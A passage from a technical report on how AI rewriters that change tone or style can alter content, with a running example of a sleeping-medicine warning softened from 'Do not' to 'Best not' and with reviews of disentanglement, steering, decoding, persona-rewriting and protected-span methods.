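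Slurs also differ from insults inside longer sentences. "Steve is not a bastard" need not disparage Steve. But a slur usually stays offensive after "not", "if" or "suppose", so denying that it applies to one person still disparages the group. A list of forbidden words therefore works better for slurs than for insults, although it will wrongly flag direct quotations and words that the target group has reclaimed, such as "queer".

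The strength of a statement depends partly on its content and partly on its wording. Changing "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" changes when the sentence is true, so on Frege's test it changes the content. But the strength of a warning also depends on whether it is phrased as an order, a recommendation or a hint, and on how serious it seems in the surrounding text. Many rewriting instructions directly affect strength. A writer told to sound confident removes hedges, and one told to sound relaxed avoids giving orders.

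Whether a reply suits someone in distress depends on the reader as well as the text. Take these two replies:

> I'm sorry, that sounds really hard. Do you want to tell me what happened?
>
> Oof, rough one! Spill the tea, what went down?

Both express sympathy and ask what happened. The second might be fine for someone whose football team has lost, but it would be cruel to someone who has just been bereaved. The property is therefore a function *P(x, u)* of the text *x* and what the system knows about the user, *u*. A safety check given only the text can't evaluate this property, and a rewriter that isn't given the user's message can preserve it only by luck.

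Some policies require a text to contain something, such as a warning or a crisis helpline number. A rewriter can break such a requirement while keeping the gist. "Call this number now" and "reach out to someone who can help" are similar in meaning, but only the first tells the reader how to reach a counsellor, and changing a single digit makes it useless. The presence of required content is the easiest of these properties to test, because a few lines of code can confirm that the exact number is still in the text. That code can't detect whether the new wording discourages people from calling.

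### The sleeping-medicine message, phrase by phrase

The playful rewrite of the sleeping-medicine message looks like a change of tone, but nearly every phrase also changes the content.

| Draft | Rewrite | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "This medicine" | "This little helper" | The product is the same, but the reader loses the reminder that it is a drug |
| "can help" | "will have" | A possibility becomes a certainty |
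| "some adults" | "you" | A claim about part of a group becomes a promise to anyone reading, including a child |
| "sleep." | "sleeping soundly!" | "Soundly" adds a claim about the quality of sleep, and the exclamation mark adds cheer |
| "Do not" | "Best not" | An order becomes a recommendation |
| "take it with" | "mixed with" | A rule about what is in the body can now sound like a rule about what is in the glass |
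| "alcohol" | "a nightcap" | All alcoholic drinks shrink to one at bedtime |

Only the exclamation mark clearly passes Frege's test. Suppose the medicine works for one adult in five. Then "can help some adults sleep" is true, but "will have you sleeping soundly" is false for four in five adult readers. The rewriter has also removed the implication that the medicine doesn't work for everyone, which could have discouraged a user from taking a second tablet when the first didn't work.

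The draft and the rewrite of the warning differ in what a reader must do to comply. Someone who drinks two glasses of wine with dinner and takes the tablet at ten o'clock has disobeyed the draft. On a natural reading of the rewrite, the same person has complied, since wine with dinner is not a nightcap and they haven't mixed the tablet with anything. The rewrite is also worded as advice, so even someone who washes the tablet down with whisky hasn't disobeyed an instruction.

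The rewrite makes a stronger claim about the benefit than the draft does, and it weakens the warning. A rule against claiming more than the draft would catch the promise of sound sleep but could let the weakened warning through. A rule against dropping anything would be more likely to catch the weakened warning, but it could miss the exaggerated promise. The rewrite therefore has to say neither more nor less than the draft.

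### Training a model to separate content from style

A developer can train a model to separate meaning from wording by learning from examples, instead of defining the line between them in words. Such models use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Similar texts usually have similar lists. An encoder splits a text's embedding into a content part and a style part, and a decoder recombines them. To rewrite a draft, the system combines the draft's content part with the style part of another text and decodes the result.

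Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, needed a similar separation to study which features of a text influence an outcome, such as how a university course's description affects enrolment. They define content as whatever the writer may not change, and leave the user to decide what that includes. For example, an instructor can make the description of a statistics course livelier but can't turn the course into organic chemistry. Sentiment can count as either content or style. Earlier work usually treats it as style, but Wibisono and Wang point out that turning a positive text into a negative one can fundamentally change its information.

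Let *h(c, s)* be the embedding of a text with content *c* and style *s*. The encoder produces a content part γ<sub>C</sub> and a style part γ<sub>S</sub>, and the decoder is *G*. Training reduces three quantities, called losses, each averaged over many examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(\gamma_C(h(c,s)),\, \gamma_S(h(c,s))) - h(c,s) \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \gamma_C(h(c,s)) - \gamma_C(h(c,s')) \rVert^2$$

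$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \gamma_S(h(c,s)) - \gamma_S(h(c',s)) \rVert^2$$

The reconstruction loss is small when the decoder can rebuild the original embedding from the two parts. The content loss is small when two texts with the same content but different styles have nearly the same content part. The style loss is small when two texts with the same style but different content have nearly the same style part.

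Each loss rules out a shortcut. Without the reconstruction loss, an encoder that turned every text into zeros would score perfectly on the other two losses. The content loss keeps the content part from holding a copy of the whole text, style included, and the style loss does the same for the style part.

Wibisono and Wang prove that separation is perfect if all three losses are exactly zero. A content loss of zero means the content part is the same in every style, so it depends on the content alone. The style part likewise depends on the style alone. If two different contents had the same content part, combining each with the same style would give the decoder identical inputs. It would then produce the same embedding for two different texts, and the reconstruction loss could not be zero.

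The proof assumes that content and style vary independently and together determine the embedding uniquely. In real training the losses never reach zero, so Wibisono and Wang can add a fourth. It pairs the content part of one text with the style part of another and measures the distance from that pair to the nearest combination in the data. A large distance suggests that the two parts don't combine freely.

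Another common method trains a classifier to predict the style label, such as "playful" or "neutral", from the content part. Developers then train the encoder to make this classifier fail, while the reconstruction loss preserves the other information. If the classifier does no better than chance, the content part seems to hold no style information.

That conclusion can be wrong. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg used this method to try to hide facts about the writers. Even when the opponent did no better than chance during training, a new classifier trained afterwards on the same encodings did substantially better.

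Adversarial training can also remove too much information. Suppose neutral and playful texts are equally common, and 60 per cent of neutral texts contain a hedge but only 10 per cent of playful ones do. A classifier that guesses "neutral" when it finds a hedge and "playful" otherwise will be right 75 per cent of the time. The opponent can therefore beat chance as long as the content part records whether there is a hedge, so training will push the encoder to drop that information. The decoder must then supply hedges according to the style. A neutral draft with a hedge would tend to lose it when rewritten as playful, even though the training worked as intended.

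### Why unlabelled text is not enough

All of these methods need labels or pairs, which are much more expensive to collect than raw text. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer, Lucic and colleagues proved that a model trained only on raw text cannot learn to separate content from style without further assumptions about the model or the data.

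A small example shows why. Suppose that one number, *c*, sets the content of every text and another, *s*, sets its style, and that both follow the standard bell curve independently. Define two new numbers:

$$u = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{c-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

By a standard property of the bell curve, *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same curve. A decoder that starts from *u* and *v* can recover *c* and *s*, and so produce exactly the same texts with the same frequencies. No amount of text can therefore reveal which pair of numbers is the real one. But if a developer took *v* to be the style, every change of style would also change the content, because raising *v* by 1 while holding *u* fixed raises *c* by about 0.71 and lowers *s* by the same amount.

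Locatello and colleagues generalised this to any number of independent factors. Each set of factors has infinitely many scrambled alternatives that fit the data equally well, and in these every new factor depends on all of the old ones. The team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets and found no reliable way to identify the well-separated ones without labels. The proof doesn't rule out a model that separates content from style because its design happens to suit the data, but its developer would need labelled examples to find out whether it does.

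### What pairs can identify

Pairs of examples remove some of the ambiguity. Von Kügelgen, Sharma, Gresele and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied a popular way of training image models. A program makes a second version of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and the model is trained to give both versions similar encodings and different pictures dissimilar ones. They proved that, under certain conditions, the encoding contains all of the content and none of the style. Their result allows style to depend on content, unlike Wibisono and Wang's, but it does not separate the content into individual facts.

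In this theorem, content is whatever the program never changes when it makes the second version, and style is whatever it sometimes changes. If the program sometimes changes the colour of a traffic light, for example, colour counts as style, and the encoding no longer distinguishes red from green.

For text, a paraphrasing model usually makes the second version. Anything it changes counts as style, even if it made the change by mistake. If it uses "do not" and "best not" interchangeably, training will make their content parts more similar. The model being trained can therefore meet its objective and still fail to preserve how strong a warning is.

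### Reviews and headlines

To test whether an embedding has been separated into content and style, Wibisono and Wang train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from one part of the embedding. If the separation worked, the content part should predict the content and do no better than chance on the style, and the style part should do the reverse. They start with simple sentences such as "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless", where the content is food or drink and the style is sentiment. Half the sentences are about food and half about drink, and half are positive and half negative, so chance is 0.5.

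| Embedding | Accuracy on food or drink | Accuracy on positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier style embedding (Patel and others, 2025) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Earlier style embedding (Wegmann and others, 2022) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| New content part | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| New style part | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The two earlier embeddings were supposed to capture only style, but a probe could nearly always predict from them whether the sentence was about food or drink. The new method separates the two labels almost perfectly.

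The probes test only these two labels, though. When the decoder rebuilt the sentence about the tempeh, "forgettable and lifeless" became "unpleasant and unattractive". A sentiment probe would label both versions negative, but the new one calls the food bad rather than dull. In another review, "magnificent and flavorful" broccoli became "delicious and delicious". The model preserved whether each opinion was positive or negative but lost the detail, even before it was asked to change the style.

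News headlines were much harder. Wibisono and Wang collected 20,000 of them and used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to write a paraphrase of each, meant to share its content, and a headline about university life with the same grammatical structure, meant to share its style. Their system reconstructed headlines well but did not separate content from style well, because the style part captured mostly grammatical structure. When it combined the content of a headline about West Australians boasting of their abundant lettuce with the style of one about Vietnam's Covid restrictions, it produced "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians".

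The paraphrases had problems too. The prompt told the model not to add, remove or interpret anything, but one paraphrase lost the word "forces". The original headline said the war in Ukraine forces the United Arab Emirates to hedge, while the paraphrase said the country was adapting to the conflict by diversifying its stance. If the content loss on this pair were zero, the content part could not record that the war had left the country no choice. The decoder still has to rebuild the original, so that information would have to go in the style part, and the system would lose it whenever it swapped the style.

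In a third experiment, on one-sentence restaurant reviews, Wibisono and Wang chose to treat sentiment as content, not style. Reviews that shared a style had the same skeleton but differed in dish, restaurant and sentiment, so encoding sentiment in the style part would have raised the style loss. They then rewrote each of ten reviews in 100 styles and scored the sentiment of the results from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive).

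The rewrites' average sentiment score had the right sign for nine of the ten reviews. The exception was a complaint about extremely over-salted chicken, whose rewrites averaged +0.53, although the scoring model may have misread some of them. Individual rewrites can also reverse the meaning when the average has the right sign. Rewrites of a complaint about an awful Pad Thai that tasted terrible averaged −0.43, but two of the nine that Wibisono and Wang print are pure praise, including "Panda's Palace serves incredible Pad Thai that tastes amazing." These examples are too few to give a failure rate, but a system that sometimes turns a complaint into a recommendation could plausibly do the same to a warning.

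### Where a warning would end up

None of these experiments included a probe for warnings or hedges. A developer could build one by labelling sentences as "never do this", "better not" or "go ahead", then testing whether the content part predicts the label while the style part does no better than chance. The high scores on food and drink give little reason to expect a good result, because those labels depend on nouns that a paraphraser has no reason to change. The difference between "do not" and "better not" depends on small words that paraphrasers often change.

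The reconstruction loss does little to preserve such small words. It measures the distance between embeddings, so if the embedding places "do not take it" close to "best not to take it", confusing the two barely increases the loss.

The available text also makes separation difficult. Wibisono and Wang assume that any content can occur in any style, and warn that separation would be difficult or impossible if, for example, all positive reviews were about food and all negative ones about drinks. Safety messages are close to this case. Strict prohibitions appear mostly in sober leaflets and on warning labels, and playful prose about medicines seldom contains any. Training on such texts therefore gives a model few examples from which to learn that a prohibition can be written playfully.

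Developers can improve the odds by choosing the pairs themselves, as Wibisono and Wang did for sentiment. Paraphrases that share content would all have to keep the exact force of the warning, and texts that share a style would have to include orders, recommendations and permissions. Someone would have to check the paraphrases, since using a language model to determine what counts as "same content" put the force of the Ukraine headline at risk.

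Some of the overlap between strength and tone would remain even with perfect pairs. Wibisono and Wang discuss a related condition for studying one feature at a time, that making a description more formal should not also change its brevity or directness. They call a change that does so "bundled". Playfulness is bundled with gentleness almost by definition, because part of sounding playful is not giving orders. If a designer decides that the warning about alcohol is content, that part of the message will therefore not sound very playful.

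## How is a rewriter told what to change and what to keep?

A designer who decides that the warning about alcohol must keep its full force needs a way to make the rewriter preserve it. Most rewriters today receive a written instruction. Developers can also teach the rule with examples, build it into a formula, adjust the model's internal activations, or lock part of the text so the rewriter can't change it. Only locking the text can guarantee that particular words survive.

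### Instructions and examples

A prompted rewriter takes in the draft, a description of the attribute to change and usually some rules about what to keep, then generates the rewrite one token at a time. The rules are only text in the prompt, as the style instructions are. The rules make faithful wording more likely and the style instructions make wording in the requested style more likely, but nothing in the computation gives either priority.

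In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrite the user's side of chat logs in the voices of invented people to make training data more varied. They instruct the model to keep the request exactly the same, leave code, quotations and numbers unchanged, and put clarity first when a style rule conflicts with it. A designer could add a safety requirement as one more line, such as "keep every prohibition as a direct order".

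Models seem to follow instructions to keep something only in part. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 markers of style in personal stories before and after models from three providers rewrote them. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice shrank the changes by about a third, but they still went in the same direction. Models may be better at keeping facts than at keeping a voice.

A short style instruction can also change content by itself. *StyleRec* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) collected rewrites in 33 plain styles, such as "humorous" or "persuasive". One source sentence says that HIV has no definitive cure but that drugs let people manage the infection and live longer. The humorous version calls HIV "a minor annoyance" and says the drugs help people "not die immediately... yet". Another source sentence says that not everyone accepts that wine has health benefits. The informal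 version begins "Wine's health benefits are a topic of debate", which partly implies that the benefits exist.

Liu and colleagues filtered their rewrites for meaning. They converted each rewrite back into a plain style and kept a pair only if both the rewrite and the converted version had a cosine similarity to the original above 0.75. (Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is 1 when they point the same way.) About a quarter of the 13,686 pairs failed. A threshold like this catches rewrites that drift off topic, but it is poorly suited to detecting a changed medical claim.

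Some style instructions also change what a text says. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, assembled 1,010 style features, including "Use euphemism for delicate topics" and "Show overwhelming joy". Their system takes a sample of writing, encodes its style as a list of numbers, and decodes the numbers into a written instruction that a language model can follow. They use the instruction to write new text, without trying to preserve any existing content. A developer who gave a rewriter the euphemism instruction would be asking it to soften warnings about overdose.

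A rewriter given writing samples in its prompt may copy their content as well as their style. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, tested a simple prompt that shows the model a person's writing and asks for a rewrite in that style. On Reddit posts, a small Llama model's rewrites averaged 23 times the length of the source, scored only 0.29 for similarity in meaning to it, and shared much of their wording with the sample. A small Qwen model scored higher on similarity, at 0.61, but also copied from the sample. When the safety check comes before the rewrite, copied text reaches the user without having been in the draft that was checked, so the samples need to be checked too.

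### Training on pairs

A developer can also train a model on pairs of drafts and finished rewrites. Training raises the probability of the finished rewrite given the draft, so the model learns to keep, add and drop the same kinds of content as the rewrites do. How well it preserves a draft's content therefore depends on the quality of the pairs.

Real pairs are scarce, so developers often make them backwards, starting from the desired output. For the character-dialogue rewriter, Zhu started with lines spoken by eight fictional characters and had a language model write a neutral version of each, which gave 8,272 pairs. Zhu then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to turn the neutral versions back into the originals. But if a neutral version loses a detail, the rewriter learns from that pair to invent one.

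The rewriter receives the neutral sentence, the character's name and the style description. Before answering, it writes a short plan of how the style should change the sentence. The first stage of training therefore minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{plan}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{output}}$$

Each loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the plan or the sentence in the training data. Zhu found that the trained model sometimes made a good plan and then failed to carry it out, so he added a second stage called direct preference optimisation. It uses a preferred output *y*⁺ and a rejected output *y*⁻ for the same draft *x*:

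$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from the end of the first stage, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred output's probability under π, divided by its probability under π₀, grows compared with the same ratio for the rejected output. The constant β, which Zhu set to 0.1, controls how much a given change in these ratios affects the loss.

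Every output consists of a plan *c* and a sentence *s*, and their log-probabilities add:

$$\log \pi(c, s \mid x) = \log \pi(c \mid x) + \log \pi(s \mid x, c)$$

If the two outputs have different plans, the model can lower the loss by learning to prefer one plan, without writing better sentences. Zhu therefore gave both outputs the same plan. The term for the plan is then added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and training can only work on the sentences.

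This table gives the results on 150 test sentences. The meaning score is the cosine similarity between the neutral sentence and the rewrite. The style score measures closeness to the character's typical lines. The valid style score is the style score, set to zero when the meaning score is 0.75 or lower.

| System | Meaning | Style | Valid style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's rewriter, both stages | 0.878 | 0.730 | 0.632 |
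| Zhu's rewriter, first stage only | 0.897 | 0.656 | 0.610 |
| Both stages, but with different plans | 0.860 | 0.731 | 0.610 |
| Ordinary training on pairs | 0.883 | 0.580 | 0.537 |
| GLM-4.7 with a prompt | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.194 |

The preference stage made the style stronger and the meaning slightly less faithful, partly because of how Zhu produced the rejected outputs. He took the character's favourite words out of the prompt, which gave sentences that were faithful but bland. The pairs therefore train the model to avoid blandness, but none includes a lively rewrite that was rejected for changing the facts. A developer who cared about warnings could add pairs in which the rejected rewrite turns "do not" into "best not". This would make the error rarer, but it could not rule the error out for any one message.

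Five people who knew the characters also rated three of the systems from 1 to 5. For keeping the meaning, they gave 3.24 to GLM-4.7, 4.41 to Zhu's rewriter and 4.47 to ordinary training, but they rated GLM-4.7 highest for naturalness. A language model used as a judge scored GLM-4.7 above ordinary training for preserving intent, 4.46 to 4.20. A developer who relied on the judge alone would have picked GLM-4.7 over ordinary training, even though the human raters found it less faithful.

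### Guiding the choice of each token

Instead of training the rewriter, a developer can let a classifier influence it while it writes. For a text *x* written from scratch and an attribute such as "playful", the target is

$$p(x \mid \text{attribute}) \propto p(x)\, p(\text{attribute} \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

The language model supplies *p(x)* and the classifier supplies *p(attribute | x)*. With λ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and a larger λ gives the classifier more influence. A rewriter also has a draft to respect. If *x* again stands for the draft and *y* for the rewrite, the formula becomes

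$$p(y \mid x, \text{attribute}) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(\text{attribute} \mid y)^{\lambda}$$

Only the first factor contains the draft, so only that factor protects the content, and raising λ makes it count for less.

Suppose the rewriter has reached the warning and is choosing between two openings. Without guidance, it gives "Do not" a probability of 0.8 and "Best not" 0.2. The classifier gives the message a 0.1 probability of being playful with the first opening and 0.6 with the second. Guidance multiplies each opening's probability by the classifier's probability raised to the power λ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At λ = 1, the products are 0.08 and 0.12, so "Best not" has a 60 per cent chance. At λ = 2, they are 0.008 and 0.072, so its chance is 90 per cent.

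A developer can include safety by multiplying by another factor, *p(safe | y)*<sup>μ</sup>. This helps only if the safety classifier distinguishes between the two openings. If it scores them at 0.99 and 0.97, then at λ = 2 the developer would have to raise μ to about 108 just to make them equally likely. With a weight that large, tiny, meaningless differences in the safety score would determine most of the other words.

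Guided decoding was a prominent method before models followed instructions well. PPLM (2020), a well-known early system, uses a classifier to adjust the language model's activations as it generates text. Researchers still use the approach to control many attributes at once. *C3TG* (2025) picks the classifiers it needs from a set of 17 and uses them to adjust token probabilities. Because it needs those probabilities at every step, it is awkward for developers who only send prompts to a company's model and get text back.

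### Scoring whole rewrites

An energy-based editor scores complete rewrites and looks for the one with the lowest total cost. For a draft *x* and a rewrite *y*, a typical cost is

$$E(y) = w_f\,F(y) + w_a\,A(y) + w_d\,D(x, y)$$

*F* is high when the text isn't fluent, *A* is high when it lacks the attribute, and *D* is high when its meaning is far from the draft's. The weights *w* set how much each term matters. The program changes a few words, recalculates the cost, and repeats. Unlike guided decoding, this method explicitly compares the rewrite with the draft. *C3TG* uses the idea in a second phase, adding penalty terms for attributes that conflict.

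The weights decide what survives. Take the first sentence of the sleeping-medicine message, "This medicine can help some adults sleep", and two playful rewrites with invented costs:

| Version | *F* | *A* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft, unchanged | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "This little helper can bring some adults sweet dreams!" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "This little helper will have you sleeping soundly!" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

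Set the weight on fluency to 1 and the weight on distance to 2, and let *w* be the weight on style. The totals are

$$E_{\text{draft}} = 0.1 + 0.9w, \qquad E_{\text{dreams}} = 0.3 + 0.5w, \qquad E_{\text{soundly}} = 0.9 + 0.1w$$

Below *w* = 0.5, leaving the draft alone gives the lowest total, so the editor changes nothing. Between 0.5 and 1.5, it picks the "sweet dreams" version, which keeps "can" and "some adults". Above 1.5, it picks "will have you sleeping soundly", which drops the qualification. At *w* = 2, the totals for the draft and the two rewrites are 1.9, 1.3 and 1.1. The editor is working correctly even when it drops the qualification, because a higher *w* tells it to give more weight to style.

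A designer could add a penalty of 2 for any rewrite without the words "some adults". The last total becomes 2.9 + 0.1*w*, and the program keeps the qualification until *w* passes 6.5. Any fixed penalty only moves the switching point. To remove that point, the program has to reject every rewrite that lacks the phrase, whatever its score.

### Steering the activations

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. Activation steering adds a fixed push to these numbers. Tran and colleagues describe the usual recipe. Take a text *y*⁺ in the wanted style and a text *y*⁻ with the same content in a contrasting style, and subtract their average activations:

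$$s = h(y^+) - h(y^-)$$

While the model rewrites a draft, add a multiple of this style vector to its activations *h*:

$$h' = h + \alpha s$$

The constant α sets the strength of the style vector. The vector contains no information about the draft, so preserving the content depends on the model still attending to the draft in its prompt while the vector steers it toward the style.

As the steering strength α increases, the push soon becomes strong enough to damage the text. On Reddit posts, Tran and colleagues found that style scores peaked near α = 0.5, after which similarity in meaning fell sharply. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven ways of asking a question and also found that a stronger push increased the wanted property but made fluency and format worse. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) says that practitioners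 currently choose α by ad hoc tuning.

Tran and colleagues choose a separate steering strength, α, for each draft. Their program tries higher and lower values, rejects outputs that repeat themselves or never finish, and penalises outputs whose word probabilities differ too much from the unsteered model's. This kept the style score at its peak with a meaning similarity of 0.69. However, none of these tests directly compares the rewrite with the draft, so a fluent sentence that turned a warning into advice could pass them all.

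Fixes for fluency have the same limit. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) scales the activations back to their original size after the push and limits how far they can move in the steering direction. These changes cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, from roughly 82 to 30, and cut repetition to about a third of its earlier level. The text reads better, but these results don't show that it keeps the draft's meaning. The same paper also steers away from toxicity, so a developer can express at least one safety requirement as a direction. As with any other push, this makes the text more likely to meet the requirement but doesn't guarantee it.

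Researchers disagree about whether steering works better than a good prompt. Tran and colleagues found that steering matched an individual author's style better than prompts that describe the style in words. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* also got better results from steering for most of its question types. But *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that simple prompting outperformed the steering methods tested. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering was as good as prompting or better for personality traits, but made the text much less relevant and coherent. Steered text scored 44.0 for relevance to the topic, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting, and 49.3 for coherence, against about 88. Drifting off topic matters more in a rewriter than in a chatbot because a rewriter has to keep the draft's content, so steering is a poor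 first choice for messages that carry warnings.

### How much fidelity does style cost?

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from Doan and colleagues, because they changed only the description of the persona. They had Gemma-4-31B rewrite each of 800 messages four times, using a different prompt each time. One prompt had no persona. Another had a one-sentence biography in the format of PersonaHub, an earlier collection. A third, in the format of the SynthPAI dataset, had a list of personal facts and a prose description of how the person writes. The fourth had the full PersonaFactory profile, which listed habits such as capitalisation, emoji, typos and sign-offs one by one.

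| Persona in the prompt | Words | Adopted the style | Kept the intent | Similarity to source | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 0.969 | 0.109 |
| One-sentence biography | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% | 0.948 | 0.195 |
| Facts and prose style description | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% | 0.924 | 0.221 |
| Full profile | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% | 0.899 | 0.284 |

The edit distance here is the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer text, and it rose with each increase in the style information given to the rewriter. Much of that rise is intended, since changing the style requires changing characters. The drawback is the fall in preserved intent, which came almost entirely from messages rewritten across languages. Rewrites using the full profile kept the intent in 89.2 per cent of those cases, compared with 99.3 per cent in English.

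Those figures come from a lenient judge. Doan and colleagues also labelled all of their roughly 2.4 million messages by a stricter standard. Only 74.0 per cent made exactly the same request as the source. Another 18.5 per cent added content, 4.1 per cent dropped some and 3.5 per cent changed the scope. The lenient judge had passed 91.5 per cent of the messages that the strict one flagged. One of these messages rewrites a request for a poem about the cosmos that includes our place within it. The Vietnamese rewrite, in the voice of a young factory worker, adds a comparison to phone-repair videos and leaves out our place in the universe.

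Most of these changes are small, and two human annotators thought the core request survived in 92 of 100 sampled messages. But a rewrite can keep the core of a message about a sleeping medicine, which is that it helps people sleep, and still lose the warning.

Style and fidelity don't trade off at a fixed rate. When Doan and colleagues told the rewriter to use at most two visible markers per message, such as slang, emoji or a greeting, style adoption fell from about 64 per cent to between 53 and 58 per cent. The messages became more natural, but the share of rewrites making the same request stayed at about 89 per cent. Presenting the same profile as separate items instead of prose raised that share by 5 points with Gemma, and judges comparing the rewrites side by side saw no difference in style.

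The choice of model mattered more than either. In a test that varied one personal trait at a time, style adoption differed by only about 2 percentage points between traits but by 35 between rewriters. Ministral-3-14B adopted the style in about 96 per cent of cases but kept the intent in only about 38 per cent, while Gemma kept the intent in about 77 per cent. Ministral also added content to 8.9 per cent of messages when it had no persona. A team that changes its rewriter model should therefore measure fidelity again, even if the prompt stays the same.

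### Setting several attributes at once

Real instructions usually combine several attributes. A house style may require text to be warm, brief, confident and suitable for a twelve-year-old, and a safety requirement adds another attribute. Control gets worse as attributes are added. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) retested several systems under equal conditions and found that they performed worse when they had to control both sentiment and topic. One system that did well on single attributes did badly on the pair, and PPLM, a method from 2020, did best.

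A rewriter told to change one attribute of a text may change others too, because attributes overlap. Tran and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite passages while changing only one aspect of style, then had another model score how much each aspect had changed. Vocabulary changed most in 98.5 per cent of the rewrites that targeted it, but the structure of the argument changed most in only 25.5 per cent of those that targeted it, since reorganising an argument tends to alter its tone, sentences and words as well. Kim and Jurgens tried to limit this overlap by never drawing two features from the same category.

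Another reason comes from the arithmetic of steering. Suppose the direction for a writer's tone is (3, 2) and the direction for structure is (3, −2). They share the first number but have opposite values for the second, which represents a trait such as sentence length. Their average is (3, 0), which keeps the shared part and loses what was distinctive about each. Every pair of directions that Tran and colleagues extracted had a large shared part. Once they removed it, 60 per cent of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions.

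The proposed remedy gives more weight to large components and to directions that agree with the others. On Reddit posts, it scored 0.485 for style and 0.694 for meaning, compared with 0.442 and 0.659 for a plain average. A single direction with no separate aspects kept the meaning best, at 0.799, but scored only 0.055 for style because it hardly changed the text.

A safety requirement competes with the other requirements if it is expressed as just one more direction, classifier or line in a prompt. If "playful" makes the rewriter less likely to give orders and "cautious" makes it more likely to, the rewriter may produce a cheerful suggestion, which satisfies neither requirement.

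### Putting text out of reach

A hard constraint is a requirement that the rewriter can't trade off against other goals. One example is a protected span, a stretch of the draft that the rewriter may not alter. Doan and colleagues protect quotations, code, web addresses and numbers. A program replaces each one with a placeholder, the model rewrites the rest, and the program puts the originals back. If a placeholder is missing after the rewrite, the program tries again, up to three times. If every attempt fails, it keeps the original message.

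That last step suits a check-then-rewrite pipeline well, because the original is the text that passed the check. The drawback is that some messages are never rewritten. The program left 146,643 messages unchanged, about 6 per cent of the total. In 45,453 of these, every attempt had lost a protected span, and in another 31,716 the rewrite was less than half the original length. Ordinary prompting would have let those rewrites through.

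Masking protects only what the program detects. A separate count using pattern-matching rules found that 98.9 per cent of messages with numbers kept them all, compared with 95.5 per cent for quotations and 90.4 per cent for code and technical names. The masking program and the counting rules probably detect slightly different things. Warnings would be harder still to protect, because they have no digits or quotation marks for a program to look for. Someone has to mark them in the draft, or a model has to find them and will sometimes miss one.

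The designer also has to decide whether to show the rewriter the protected text. If a placeholder replaces "Do not take it with alcohol", the rewriter can't soften the warning, but it might undercut it by writing "wind down however you like" just before it. If the rewriter is given the sentence itself, it can make the surrounding text fit, but the program must then check that the sentence is unchanged.

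A required phrase is a looser constraint, because the text has to contain certain words but the rewriter can put them anywhere. The program can search for the phrase in the finished text, or it can enforce the requirement during writing by giving the end-of-message token a probability of zero until the phrase has appeared. A prompt, a classifier's weight or a steering vector can't set a probability to exactly zero. But the surrounding words may undermine the phrase. "Gone are the days of 'Do not take it with alcohol'!" contains every required word but implies that the warning no longer applies.

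A template with free slots is the strictest design. The safety text is fixed and the rewriter works only in the gaps:

> [greeting] This medicine can help some adults sleep. Do not take it with alcohol. [sign-off]

If the gaps are filled from a list of six greetings and a list of five sign-offs, a person can check all 30 possible messages, as with Rasa's fixed variants. If a model writes the gaps freely, it still can't edit the warning, but it can undermine it with a sign-off such as "Sleep tight, and save me a glass of red!"

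## How much of the content survives a rewrite?

A protected span survives word for word, but most rewriters work on unprotected text. Researchers have measured how content changes when a model rewrites student essays, business documents, medical histories and translations. The topic and most of the facts usually survive. How much of the rest survives depends on the instruction, the model, the number of rewrites and how the researchers measure it.

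### Asking only for grammar

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay argued for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on every draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

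One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to revise the essay for grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion that America isn't ready. Claude also dropped "perhaps" and added a claim that the tension will last until production costs fall. No grammatical error in the student's sentence required these changes.

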